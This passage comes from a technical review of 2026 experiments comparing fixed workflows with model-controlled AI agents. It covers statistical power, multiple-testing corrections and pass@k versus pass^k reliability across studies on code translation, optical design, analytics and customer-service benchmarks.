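If the arms are truly equal, the earlier formula gives the required number of tasks, with the margin in place of Δ. With the same variances and five trials per task, a 5-point margin requires 347 tasks. If the workflow is really 2 points worse, it is 3 points from the margin, and the number rises to 964. If it is 2 points better, 177 tasks are enough.

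Showing that two arms are equivalent, meaning that neither is worse by more than the margin, is harder because both ends of the interval must fall within the margin. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans an experiment with the equivalent of 400 to 550 independent pairs, enough to detect differences of 8 to 10 points. It calculates that showing equivalence within 5 points would need about 1,500 pairs, unless a pilot shows that pairing removes more of the noise.

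The margin has to be fixed before the results are in. It also has to apply to the metric that matters for the job.

### Testing several metrics at once

An experiment on agents and workflows usually compares them on at least three metrics: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. Testing each at the 5% level gives more than a 5% chance that at least one difference will look significant when the arms are identical. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With three tests, each is done at the 1.67% level, and keeping 80% power for each requires a third more tasks, or 463 instead of 347 in the worked example.

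Holm's version of the Bonferroni correction is never less powerful than the original. For three comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against 5%/3, the next against 5%/2 and the largest against 5%, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used it when checking whether a larger language model helped some agents more than others. Two of the three pairs of agents still differed significantly after the adjustment.

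Detecting a difference takes more tasks when a study compares many configurations. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, corrected for comparing every possible pair of 37 models. With 100 items, this correction raised the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Recovering the original sensitivity would take nearly three times as many items.

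Testing outcomes in a fixed order avoids the correction for multiple tests. Xu and Wu named one main outcome and tested the related one only if the main result was significant, so they could test both at the full 5% significance level. If the main result isn't significant, the related outcome can't be tested, so this method is a poor choice when the experimenter has no clear priority between the two.

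The claim that an agent leads on pass@k and trails on pass^k needs no correction for running two tests, because it requires both to be significant. That requirement lowers power. Two tests with 80% power each may both succeed only 64% of the time if their errors are unrelated, so an experiment designed to detect a reversal should have about 90% power on each. Skipping the correction is valid only if the experimenter chose k in advance. Someone who tries every k from 2 to 20 and reports the one with the clearest reversal has run 38 tests.

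## Experiments that give control of the steps to the model or to a fixed program

To measure the effect of autonomy alone, an experiment must keep the model, prompts, tools and tasks the same and change only whether the model or a fixed program decides the next step. Few studies come close to this, and many also change the tools, the budget or the amount of human work put into one configuration. The τ-bench comparison of three customer-service designs was too small to distinguish their performance. Most studies run each task once or report only averages, so they provide much more evidence about average success (pass@1) than about pass@k or pass^k.

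### Translating COBOL programs into Python

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) has the cleanest design. Three models translated a standard suite of 382 programs into Python from COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still use. In one arm, a fixed program applied the model's edits, validated them and ran the tests in the same order every time, and it also controlled retries and stopping. In the other arm, the model controlled all of this. Both arms had the same prompts and the same six tools.

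| Model | Control | Full-pass success rate | Average partial score | 5th-percentile partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 0.902 | 0.966 | 0.959 |
| | Model | 0.918 | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 0.910 | 0.969 | 0.962 |
| | Model | 0.937 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Fixed | 0.872 | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| | Model | 0.906 | 0.958 | 0.941 |

A run counts as a full pass if the Python program finishes without an error and passes every test, so the success rate is pass@1. The partial score is the share of tests that a translation passes. For the last column, Lwin and Kumar took the 5th percentile of the scores from each program's repeated runs and averaged it over the programs.

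Model control has the higher success rate with all three models, while fixed control has the higher partial scores. This can happen if model control fails fewer programs but fails more tests in each of them. Suppose each arm translates ten programs with ten tests each. If fixed control failed one test in each of two programs, it would have a success rate of 80% and an average score of 98%. If model control failed five tests in a single program, it would have a success rate of 90% and an average score of 95%.

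The published averages fit this pattern. Every successful run has a partial score of 1, so all the lost credit comes from failed runs. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the fixed arm lost an average of 0.031 per run and failed 9.0% of its runs, so its failed runs passed about 66% of their tests on average. The same calculation gives 43% for the model-controlled arm. With the other two models, failed runs passed 65–70% of their tests under fixed control and 55–56% under model control.

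Which arm is better then depends on what happens to a failed translation. A programmer who repairs failures by hand might prefer the fixed arm for its near misses. The arm with the model in control would be better if an automatic process discards every translation that doesn't fully pass.

Lwin and Kumar do not state how many times they ran each program or give uncertainty intervals. With one run per program and no benefit from pairing, the standard error of the difference in success rates would be about 2 points, similar to the gaps of 1.6 to 3.4 points. Pairing and repeated runs would reduce it by an unknown amount. The gaps go in the same direction for all three models, but this is weaker support than three separate experiments would give, because the models all translated the same programs.

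They also conclude that fixed control makes results less variable. The evidence comes mostly from Grok, whose 5th-percentile score is 0.017 below its average under model control and 0.010 below it under fixed control. With Claude, the gaps are 0.008 and 0.007. With GPT, the gap is larger under fixed control, at 0.007 compared with 0.006 under model control. GPT's better low scores under fixed control therefore reflect a higher average, not a narrower spread.

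These figures do not determine pass@k or pass^k. A success rate of 0.918 is compatible with any pass^3 from 0.774 to 0.918 and any pass@3 from 0.918 to 0.999. For the fixed arm's 0.902, the ranges are 0.734 to 0.902 and 0.902 to 0.999, so either arm could score higher on either measure. The partial scores do not help, because a translation that fails the same test every time has a stable partial score but a pass^k of zero.

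A second set of results covers one final translation of each program. Neither arm failed any tests outside a group of debugging programs. Lwin and Kumar don't explain how they chose the final translations. If they picked each one from several runs, the results would suggest that both arms can fully translate nearly the same programs at least once. The counts are also hard to trust. In the largest group of programs, the translations are listed with 4,390 and 4,375 passed tests, although the original COBOL passed everything with only 4,352. The printed totals for both arms are also lower than the sums of their rows.

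The difference in cost is much clearer. Fixed control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens, and for programs that read and write sequential files, a successful translation cost about $40 with fixed control and more than $140 with model control. Because the suite's tests can identify a good translation, an operator could spend the savings on two more fixed attempts. These might raise the fixed arm's success rate above the model-controlled arm's, depending on how often the fixed arm's failures recur, which can't be determined from the averages.

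### Exact repeatability and the wording of a plan

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) measured repeatability directly by running every combination of task, model and type of control 100 times. One task was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, four of which had invalid data. The other was to classify ten contract clauses. Both tasks follow the same four steps: load the data, validate it, calculate or classify, and write a report.

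In the baseline, the model called tools freely. The first harness fixed the order of the steps, allowed only one tool per step, checked the output and limited retries. Dhage measured the share of runs whose complete trace exactly matched the most common one in their group of 100. A later version of the harness also required the model to write its plan in a fixed format.

| Task | Model | Free agent | First harness | Harness with fixed plan format |
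|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract clauses | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loan losses | Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract clauses | Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The first harness improved exact repeatability in one case, worsened it in two and made no significant difference in the fourth. Dhage's permutation tests give p-values of 0.038 or less for the three changes. An ordinary comparison of two proportions is less decisive, with p-values of about 0.08 for Qwen on contract clauses, 0.07 for Gemma on loan losses and 0.01 for Gemma on contract clauses.

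Dhage found that runs could appear less alike when the order of the steps was forced because the trace included the plan that the model wrote in its own words before starting work. A run that planned to "load_document" did not match one that planned to "Load Document", even if everything afterwards was identical. The tool calls, steps and outputs were close to perfectly consistent with or without the harness, so the changes in the table mostly reflect which wording happened to be common in each batch of runs.

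The fixed format removed this variation in two ways. The model had to list each step with its tool, and the harness rejected any list that did not match the required procedure. The log then recorded the approved list in a standard form instead of the model's own text. Since each task had only one acceptable plan, every run that passed the check had the same plan in its log. The rise to between 0.98 and 1.00 is thus partly a result of standardizing the record, and it does not show that the agent's work became that much more repeatable. (The abstract reports 1.000 in all four cases, but in the 0.98 case the model failed to call a required tool in two runs.)

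In Yagubyan's experiment, agents with more consistent tool sequences were correct more often, but in Dhage's, success depended little on exact repeatability. The success rate was between 0.97 and 1.00 in every case even before Dhage standardized the plans. Qwen's passes on the loan task rose from 97 in 100 with the free agent to 98 with the full harness. That would raise the estimate of pass^8 from 0.78 to 0.85, but the whole increase depends on one run.

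A hundred runs per case is unusually many, but it cannot compensate for having two easy tasks. The free agent had almost no room to improve on either pass@k or pass^k, and it had no reason to depart from the obvious order. The harness may still be worth using where an auditor requires a standard record. It used about 15–17% fewer tokens than the free agent, but it took 41–47% longer with Gemma and less time with Qwen.

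### Three levels of autonomy in optical design

Harder tasks leave more room for the arms to differ. *HALO* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 52 problems in nanophotonics, the design of tiny structures that control light. Twenty came from the researchers' own laboratory, 21 came from published papers, and 11 were open-ended versions of the published designs. The model had to turn a short description into a design, simulate it and revise it using the results.

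They compared three configurations:

- The fixed workflow calls the model once per round to fill in a structured design, then validates and simulates it in a set order.
- The structured agent chooses its own steps and can work with files, but has to run its simulations through the same structured interface.
- The coding agent also chooses its own steps, and it writes and runs its own simulation code.

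The table gives the number of tasks each configuration solved, calculated from the published success rates. The percentages are averages over the three groups of tasks, so the 11 open-ended tasks together count as much as the 21 from papers.

| Model | Fixed workflow | Structured agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 (50.1%) | 7 (11.6%) | 18 (32.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 (60.5%) | 21 (37.0%) | 18 (33.8%) |
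| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 34 (65.4%) | 35 (65.6%) | 36 (68.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 (56.0%) | 27 (49.8%) | 30 (54.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 (69.1%) | 37 (68.9%) | 43 (79.8%) |

The value of autonomy depends heavily on the model. The fixed workflow was far ahead with the two Gemini 2.5 models, and the configurations were close with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the coding agent had the best result in the study. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models make better use of the freedom to write code, which is plausible, though five models is a small sample for establishing a trend.

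The fixed workflow and the structured agent use the same simulation interface, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of who controls the steps. The structured agent never leads by more than one task, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it trails by 20. That deficit would be significant in McNemar's test however the successes overlapped. The coding agent's lead with Sonnet cannot be attributed to control of the steps alone, because that agent also ran simulations differently.

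That lead, 79.8% to 69.1%, is also less certain than it looks because it amounts to only five tasks. Even if the coding agent solved every task that the workflow solved, plus five that only it solved, the exact p-value would be 0.063. Any other overlap would give a higher one. The workflow's nine-task lead over the coding agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash is significant only if the coding agent solved no more than four tasks that the workflow failed.

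The checks also varied between the arms, because in each run the model under test wrote the script that decided whether its design passed. Zhang and colleagues asked optics experts to review the written explanations of the results, but a lenient script could still have helped one arm. The results are therefore best read as comparisons of complete systems, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe them.

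Each configuration had one run per task, so the results don't measure repeatability. The coding agent with Sonnet solved 43 of 52 tasks. It might solve the same 43 every time, giving a pass^3 of 0.83, or it might have the same chance of success on each task, giving a pass^3 of 0.57. Each run could include up to five rounds of design, but each round builds on the results of the last, so the rounds are not separate trials and success within five rounds is still pass@1.

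Of the coding agent's 115 failures across the five models, 50 came from faulty code, tool errors, or missing or misplaced files. None of the fixed workflow's 100 failures were of these kinds. A coding mistake may well disappear on a second attempt, in which case the coding agent would gain more from retries than its single-run score suggests. But the fixed workflow could be retried more times with the same number of tokens. With Sonnet, it used 314,000 tokens per run on average, against 1.37 million for the coding agent.

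### Tasks where the agent gained most

Agents have a much larger advantage when the working environment contains information they need that a fixed program does not fetch. Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, tested this on broken research code. They made 130 test cases by introducing errors, such as wrong file paths, missing packages and deleted functions, into the working code of five published studies. A repair counted only if the code reproduced the original results.

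The bounded arm was a prompt pipeline in which program code ran the script, sent it to the model with any error messages, and ran the corrected version, for up to five rounds. The fullest version of the prompt also included the paper and the supporting scripts. The agentic arms ran the same model, Qwen3-Coder, in two coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, which could inspect files, edit them and rerun the analysis as they chose.

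| Type of error | Prompt pipeline | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple faults such as wrong paths | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Faults that need changes to the code | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Missing parts of the analysis | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The largest gain, 43 points, came on the simplest errors. An agent can list a folder to find the right path, whereas the pipeline's model has to guess it from the script and the error message. A programmer could add a folder listing to the pipeline, so part of the gain may come from access to the files rather than from control of the steps.

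The arms also had different limits on time and retries. The agents could work until the reproduction succeeded, for up to 20 minutes, whereas the pipeline retried only if the script failed to run. The agents' containers also included the correct results, for use in the final check. Shah and colleagues inspected the logs and found that no agent had read these results before finishing its repair.

Some of the percentages must come from different numbers of cases. For the simple faults, the pipeline's 52.9% fits 18 of 34, but Claude Code's 96.3% fits 26 of 27 and is impossible with 34. If Claude Code had failed all seven missing cases, its rate would still be 76%, so the missing cases cannot fully explain its advantage over the pipeline.

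The agent program and the model also affected success. With the same model, Claude Code scored 13 to 15 points higher than OpenCode. Replacing Qwen3-Coder with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the pipeline's success on the second type of error to as much as 78.7%, slightly above OpenCode with Qwen. Shah and colleagues do not report repeated runs of the same case, so the experiment shows a large gain in average success but does not measure consistency.

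An agent can also produce usable output more often. *When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026) used one model to match passages of 452 classical texts, in languages such as Sanskrit and Tibetan, with their English translations. A single call to the model, the simplest bounded configuration, recovered almost as many of the human editors' matches as an agent did. The agent led by 0.5 points (interval −0.02 to 1.17). But the agent returned output in the required structure for all 452 texts and the single call for only 437, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. An agent can check and correct its output before finishing, which may reduce the random failures that lower pass^k.

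On ten long texts, the agent recovered 84% of the matches and the single call recovered 71%. After Metzger cut the texts into shorter pieces, both reached 93%. He used the correct answers to decide where to cut, which a real program could not do, but the result suggests that the agent's main advantage was handling long texts. A fixed step that divided the texts well might have provided the same benefit.

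In *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization*, Vonderhorst, Ai and colleagues (2026) ran 15 tasks ten times each, enough to examine repeatability. With GPT-5.2, the general coding agent Codex finished every run without an execution error, while ChatVis, a specialized system that writes scripts for one visualization program, finished 45%. Codex had a higher average quality score (69 out of 100, against 37) and varied less between trials (a standard deviation of 1.9 points, against 4.9). This is the opposite of what the common belief about autonomy predicts. However, the two systems differ in much more than what controls the steps, and Codex read about 95 times as many tokens.

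Vonderhorst and colleagues also plot pass@k and pass^k, but they describe the curves inconsistently. They list ChatVis among the leaders in the caption, but say in the main text that the coding agents dominate pass@k. Readers therefore cannot tell from the curves how ChatVis ranks against the coding agents.

In software repair, each approach has outperformed the other in one comparison. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the fixed pipeline Agentless solved 38.8% of problems with GPT-4o, while SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its steps, solved 23.2%. *OmniCode* (2026) reports that, on a different benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-agent outperformed the pipeline-based Aider in most programming languages and types of task. Neither comparison isolates the effect of control over the steps, because the programs also differ in their tools and prompts.

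### Tasks where fixed control gained most

A fixed workflow contains its author's knowledge of how to do the job, which can make it look better than an agent that has to work out the procedure alone. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, built fixed workflows for 19 benchmarks and compared each with a ReAct agent that used the same model and tools. The workflows averaged 0.64 and the agents 0.56, and the workflows cost less than half as much. The workflows led on 12 benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 0.75 to 0.32 on questions about financial reports. The agents led on seven, including τ-bench's retail tasks, but never by more than 0.09.

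The researchers had spent about six weeks designing the workflows and tuning them on practice data. The agents received the tools from that work but only a default prompt, without the procedure. The comparison is a fair test of whether designing a workflow is worth the effort, but a weaker test of autonomy, because an agent with the same procedure in its instructions might have done better. The results are also averages, so pass@k and pass^k are unknown.

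Wang, Zheng and Wei (2026), in *COVENANT*, gave agents written instructions for 120 tasks, then repeated the tasks with a controller that had converted those instructions into a graph. The controller showed the agent one step at a time and moved on only when the result passed its checks. It improved results for all 25 pairs of agent program and model (five of each), and overall success rose from 43.2% to 73.1%. The 3,000 runs in each arm repeat the same 120 tasks across different pairs, so they do not measure how consistently any one pair performs when it repeats a task.

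In a smaller experiment on 85 tasks, Wang and colleagues varied the controller. The agent alone succeeded on 40.0% of tasks. When it could choose only among actions whose preconditions were met, it succeeded on 42.4%. When the controller chose the next step instead, success rose to 70.6%, and checking each result raised it to 74.1%. Most of the gain came when the controller took over choosing the next step, though the comparison is imperfect because the variants ran on two versions of the software.

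Airline bookings were the exception, with success 4 points lower under the controller. Five tasks made up 62 of the 73 cases in which only the uncontrolled agent succeeded. One of them required canceling every reservation that met certain conditions. The graph could not represent repeated cancellations, and the controlled agent often canceled one reservation and stopped. The controlled agent did worse on this task in 24 of the 25 pairs. More attempts would probably help little with such a failure, because the program lacks the necessary step. On tasks like this, an agent could lead on pass@k even if the workflow did better almost everywhere else.

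Luo and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on consistency, because they ran every case three times and reported both pass@1 and pass^3. They compared a single agent with STAGE, their code-controlled graph of small tasks. STAGE scored higher on both measures in all 18 combinations of workflow and model. The gain in pass^3 ranged from 7.5 to 66 points.

They do not report pass@3, but its possible range can be calculated from the published figures. For telecom support with Amazon Nova 2 Lite, those figures are consistent with 40 tasks run three times each. The single agent passed 73 of the 120 runs, including all three runs of 11 tasks. Its other 40 passes were spread over 20 to 29 tasks, because 29 tasks remained and none of them passed more than twice. Its pass@3 was therefore between 77.5% and 100%, and the same calculation gives a range of 80% to 100% for STAGE. The agent could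 have beaten STAGE on pass@3 even though it trailed by 30 points on pass^3.

The same calculation shows that STAGE must have led on pass@3 in eight of the 18 combinations, including all three on detecting forged payslips. In at least those eight, giving the model control lowered both best-case success and consistency. In the other ten, the single agent might have matched or beaten STAGE. For example, on card disputes with GPT-5.6 Luna, STAGE passed 48 of 50 cases every time and the other two never, so its pass@3 was exactly 96%, while the single agent's was between 80% and 100%.

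These comparisons change more than what controls the steps. STAGE also divides the policy among the tasks, stores facts in a shared memory and checks the form of each result. The cheaper models in the fixed arm also followed graphs that Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, had helped to write and people had then reviewed.

A hybrid of the two designs, in which the model chooses the next small task, comes closer to isolating the effect of control over the steps. The table shows pass^3 for the four combinations that Luo and colleagues tested.

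| Workflow and model | Single agent | Small tasks, model chooses the next | Small tasks, code chooses the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5% | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 72.5% |
| Card disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.0% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Card disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 34.0% | 90.0% |

Letting the model choose the next task lowered pass^3 by 12 to 56 points. The model could jump to any task in the graph, including tasks that the policy did not allow at that point, and limiting its choice to permitted tasks might have lowered the score less. Control was not the only factor, because pass^3 also fell by 22.5 to 74 points when code still chose the order but every task came with the entire policy.

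Luo and colleagues report only pass^3 for the hybrid. A lower pass^3 can mean that the model succeeds less often on average, that its results vary more from run to run, or both. In this experiment, control by code produced more cases in which all three runs succeeded, but determining how much of the improvement was in consistency would require pass@1 or the results of individual runs.

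## Experiments that turn an agent's procedure into a workflow or add workflow guidance

Programmers can let an agent do a job, then have a coding model turn a successful run into a workflow, a program that calls a language model only at set points. The resulting program is a bounded configuration. Programmers can also leave the agent in control and give it a workflow as advice, which keeps the configuration agentic.

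### Compiling analytics requests into programs

*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyst who asks an agent every Monday to update a workbook of rental listings and flag likely scams. In the compiled version, code fetches and merges the listings. The program calls a model only to match an unfamiliar city name to a sheet, to judge whether a listing is a scam, and to word the closing summary.

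The experiment tested the method on the 120 analytics tasks in WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks built from 69 request templates with ten instances each. Twelve of those templates are for analytics, and a typical request is to plot a metric if it has fallen by more than some percentage. The experiment excluded the other categories because most of their tasks edit a single record, so runs have little room to differ.

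A plain agent attempted every task three times, and WorkBench's grader picked the best run for each template. A coding agent using Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program from that run and the template, and a skill (written instructions for the agent) from the same run. All three arms then used Claude Haiku 4.5, with three runs per task.

| | Plain agent | Agent with skill | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|
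| Success rate (pass@1) | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| Correct in all three runs (pass^3) | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Correct in at least one run (pass@3) | 94–100% | 97–99% | 100% |
| Same tool calls as in the first run | 72% | 97% | 100% |
| Input tokens per run | 21,986 | 23,138 | 321 |

Sabouri and colleagues do not report pass@3, but their error counts put bounds on it. The plain agent made 39 errors in 360 runs, spread over 25 tasks, so it failed at most seven tasks all three times. The agent with the skill made 11 errors on five tasks, so it must have failed at least one task all three times.

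Most of those 11 errors came from one template, which asks about a metric's percentage growth. The reference run had compared totals instead of percentage growth. Both methods gave the same answer on that instance, so the grader accepted the run and the shortcut went into the skill. On that template, the agent with the skill succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the plain agent. The skill made the agent more consistent overall, but it also led the agent to repeat this mistake. The coding agent noticed and corrected the shortcut when it planned the program.

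The programs' perfect score is weaker evidence than 360 successes would normally be, because there were only 12 templates and the programs made identical tool calls every time, so the second and third runs added little. Sabouri and colleagues had also improved their instructions for writing programs after earlier programs scored 88% when written from a run alone and 96% when written from a template alone. They mention no separate set of tasks for this tuning.

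The programs solved all 108 instances not used to produce a reference run, nine for each template. The agent with the skill solved 96% of these and the plain agent 90%. Even with the improved instructions, programs written from a run alone failed on some unseen instances, while programs written from the template alone solved them all. Unlike a single successful run, the template shows which parts of the request can change.

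The gap between the agent with skills and the programs was much larger when one prompt combined several requests. The agent's accuracy fell to about 23% on these prompts, while the programs were always correct. When a prompt contained ten requests, repeated runs of the agent matched the outcome of its first run only 10% of the time. The agent seemed to mix up the skills, adding plots that nobody had requested and leaving out others.

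### Three recurring requests in AppWorld

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The test covered three kinds of request: following popular artists of a given genre, moving one alarm and disabling the rest, and deleting songs released before or after a given year. A compiler agent used 46 successful traces to write a graph of steps for each kind of request. Most steps are ordinary code, but in some a model chooses from a fixed list, such as the genres in the app.

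On 30 new instances, ten of each kind, the compiled workflows succeeded every time and the original agent succeeded 29 times. In its one failure, which was minor, the agent set the alarms correctly but returned a time where the test expected an empty answer. The median workflow run was 98 times cheaper and 76 times faster than the agent's. Creating a workflow, including the traces, cost as much as the workflow saved over 31 to 50 runs.

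Each arm ran each instance once, so the study measures neither pass@k nor pass^k. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 90%. They claim lower cost at similar success, not higher success. The song workflow never calls a model, so repeated runs should give the same result if the data stays the same. The other two make one or two model calls per run, and their repeatability is unknown.

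Another arm suggests that the workflows' accuracy did not come from fixed control. The researchers put all the traces for a kind of request into one prompt and asked the model to write new code for each instance. This also solved all 30, but at three times the agent's average cost, so compiling the procedure mainly saved money on these tasks.

The new instances had different users and data, but every instruction in them had already appeared in the traces. When the compiler received one trace, the alarm workflow solved four of ten instances and the song workflow two, because the compiler had treated details of that trace as fixed. For example, it could produce a workflow that always moves an alarm in the same direction. With three traces, each workflow solved all ten. García-Carrasco and colleagues warn that three would not be enough if requests varied in a way those traces did not show.

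### Lost coverage and the choice of tasks

A compiled program needs a fallback for requests it can't handle. Sabouri and colleagues plan to pass them to an agent, and García-Carrasco and colleagues also leave such a fallback to future work. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) include a router that returns unmatched requests to the general agent, but they did not measure how often it routes requests correctly. Routing errors could be costly, since one of their workflows requests money through a payment app.

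El Yadouni and Li's compiler rejected one of its two test requests because the traces didn't fully determine an irreversible action. For the other, a payment request, they left out each instance in turn, compiled the rest and tested the program on the one left out. The program scored 15 out of 21 on the benchmark's checks. In the failing case, it needed a branch that no other trace contained, so it stopped with a request for help, which is safer than guessing but left the payment request incomplete.

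Recording a procedure can raise repeatability without raising average success. In *Good to Go*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) record an agent's first run of a scheduled task and replay the same tool calls afterwards. If the recorded run is correct with probability p and the task's structure never changes, then all k runs are correct with probability p, instead of p^k, and otherwise all are wrong. The chance of all k runs being correct (pass^k) therefore equals the chance of at least one being correct (pass@k). With p = 0.7, recording one run raises pass^8 from 0.058 to 0.7 and lowers pass@8 from almost 1 to 0.7.

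Wang and colleagues replayed one recording 100 times and got the same sequence of tools each time, which shows repeatability but not correctness. They report a headline success rate of 99% but give no table of results to support it.

Choosing a successful run to record removes much of the loss. If a grader can pick a correct run out of three, the recording is correct with probability 1 − 0.3^3 = 0.973, which is the agent's pass@3. The developer uses the retries and the grader once, in advance, to make later runs dependable. This is a sensible way to build a program, but testing it only on tasks with a successful run excludes those on which it would always fail.

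Suppose 60% of a company's requests are of recurring types. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on these and 0.7 on the rest. The program always succeeds on the recurring requests but cannot do the others.

| Requests tested | Configuration | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring only | Agent | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.729 |
| | Program | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All | Agent | 0.82 | 0.989 | 0.575 |
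| | Program | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| | Program, with the agent handling the rest | 0.88 | 0.989 | 0.737 |

A test on the recurring requests alone would show the program ahead of the agent on every measure. Across all requests, the program is far behind the agent on pass@1 and pass@3, and its lead on pass^3 almost disappears. Sending the other requests to the agent restores pass@3 and keeps most of the gain in pass^3. But if the router always sent a tenth of those other requests to the program by mistake, pass@3 would fall to 0.950, below the agent's.

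The FlashScript experiment covers 12 of WorkBench's 69 templates, or 17% of its tasks. The results show that programs work well on the templates the researchers chose, but not whether the coding agent could have written equally good programs for the other 57. The plain agent had already succeeded at least once on 94% or more of the chosen tasks, so the program had much more room to improve consistency than to raise the share of tasks solved at least once.

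### Giving a free agent a workflow as advice

*WISE-Flow* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent workflow guidance but leaves it free to choose its actions. The system uses a model to turn logs of past customer-service conversations into workflows, with conditions that should hold before each action. During a new conversation, it finds similar workflows, estimates how far the agent has got, and suggests next steps along with any conditions not yet met.

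Zhou and colleagues tested it on 114 telecom support tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, running each task three times. The comparison included the free ReAct loop and a plain agent (LLM-only) with no prescribed format for its reasoning. They do not report pass@3, so the last column is calculated as 3 × pass^1 − 3 × pass^2 + pass^3, which equals pass@3 when each task is run exactly three times.

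| Model | Method | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | LLM-only | 39.5% | 22.2% | 13.2% | 65% |
| | ReAct | 34.8% | 22.2% | 18.4% | 56% |
| | WISE-Flow | 39.5% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM-only | 46.2% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 64% |
| | ReAct | 50.6% | 35.9% | 27.8% | 72% |
| | WISE-Flow | 56.4% | 46.8% | 42.1% | 71% |

WISE-Flow ties with LLM-only at k = 1 with Qwen3 and otherwise leads both LLM-only and ReAct at every k. With Qwen3, ReAct starts below LLM-only, draws level at k = 2 and leads at k = 3. Reflexion and AutoGuide, which like WISE-Flow reuse past experience, also start below LLM-only with Qwen3 and pass it at k = 3, while REMEMBERER, another such method, stays below it at every k. With Claude, only AutoGuide starts below LLM-only, and it leads from k = 2.

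The effect of workflow advice on consistency depends on the model. With Claude, WISE-Flow's lead over ReAct grows from 5.8 points on pass^1 to 14.3 on pass^3, while the two are about level on pass@3. ReAct's figures for Claude don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so its pass@3 is approximate. With Qwen3, WISE-Flow's lead over ReAct shrinks from 4.7 points on pass^1 to 0.9 on pass^3, which is one task. LLM-only and WISE-Flow tie on average success with Qwen3, but LLM-only leads on pass@3 and WISE-Flow leads on pass^3. A trade-off between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time would produce this reversal, but LLM-only's lead on pass@3 is only about three tasks.

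The test also favored WISE-Flow because its workflows came from ten earlier attempts at the same 114 tasks. On ToolSandbox, another benchmark, its results dropped clearly without experience from the task being tested, though it still beat several other methods. The telecom results therefore describe an agent that has seen each request before, an advantage compiled programs also have.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) adds a second model that tracks the conversation's position in a graph of the company's policy and gives the agent the next step. The software also blocks the agent's first unauthorized change to the records after each customer message. With GPT 5.4 and four runs of the same telecom tasks, pass^1 rose from 38.4% with ReAct to 86.6%, and pass^4 from 19.3% to 61.4%.

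Kang and colleagues do not report pass@4, but their totals imply that PolicyGuide passed at least 109 of the 114 tasks at least once and that ReAct passed at most 109. The guidance therefore made the agent far more consistent without reducing the number of tasks it passed at least once. On retail tasks, the guidance raised pass^4 only from 59.6% to 61.4%, a difference of two tasks.

A workflow can reduce consistency when an agent has to read and follow it by itself. On a subset of 40 retail tasks, Kang and colleagues put the same graph into the agent's own instructions and removed the second model. Pass^4 was 35.0%, compared with 57.5% for ReAct and 72.5% for the full system. On airline and telecom tasks, putting the graph in the instructions helped slightly.

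### Guidance that raised both measures

Among these studies, only *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both any-of-k success (pass@k) and all-of-k success for every arm. The papers on FlashScript, WISE-Flow and PolicyGuide report all-of-k success but not pass@k for either arm, and the typed-workflow study has only single runs.

SWE-Doctor repairs software in three stages. A model first lists the separate behaviors requested in a bug report and writes a test for each. It then runs the tests in a debugger and records where the fault seems to be and how the failure arises. Finally, an ordinary coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, receives this diagnosis and writes the repair. The order of the stages is fixed, but the agent in the last stage chooses its own actions.

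Guo and colleagues ran it five times on 50 problems from SWE-bench Pro with GPT-5.4-mini, alongside mini-SWE-agent without the diagnosis and a third agent that builds its own tools as it works.

| Agent | Average success | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.4% | 58% | 24% |
| live-SWE-agent | 45.2% | 62% | 24% |
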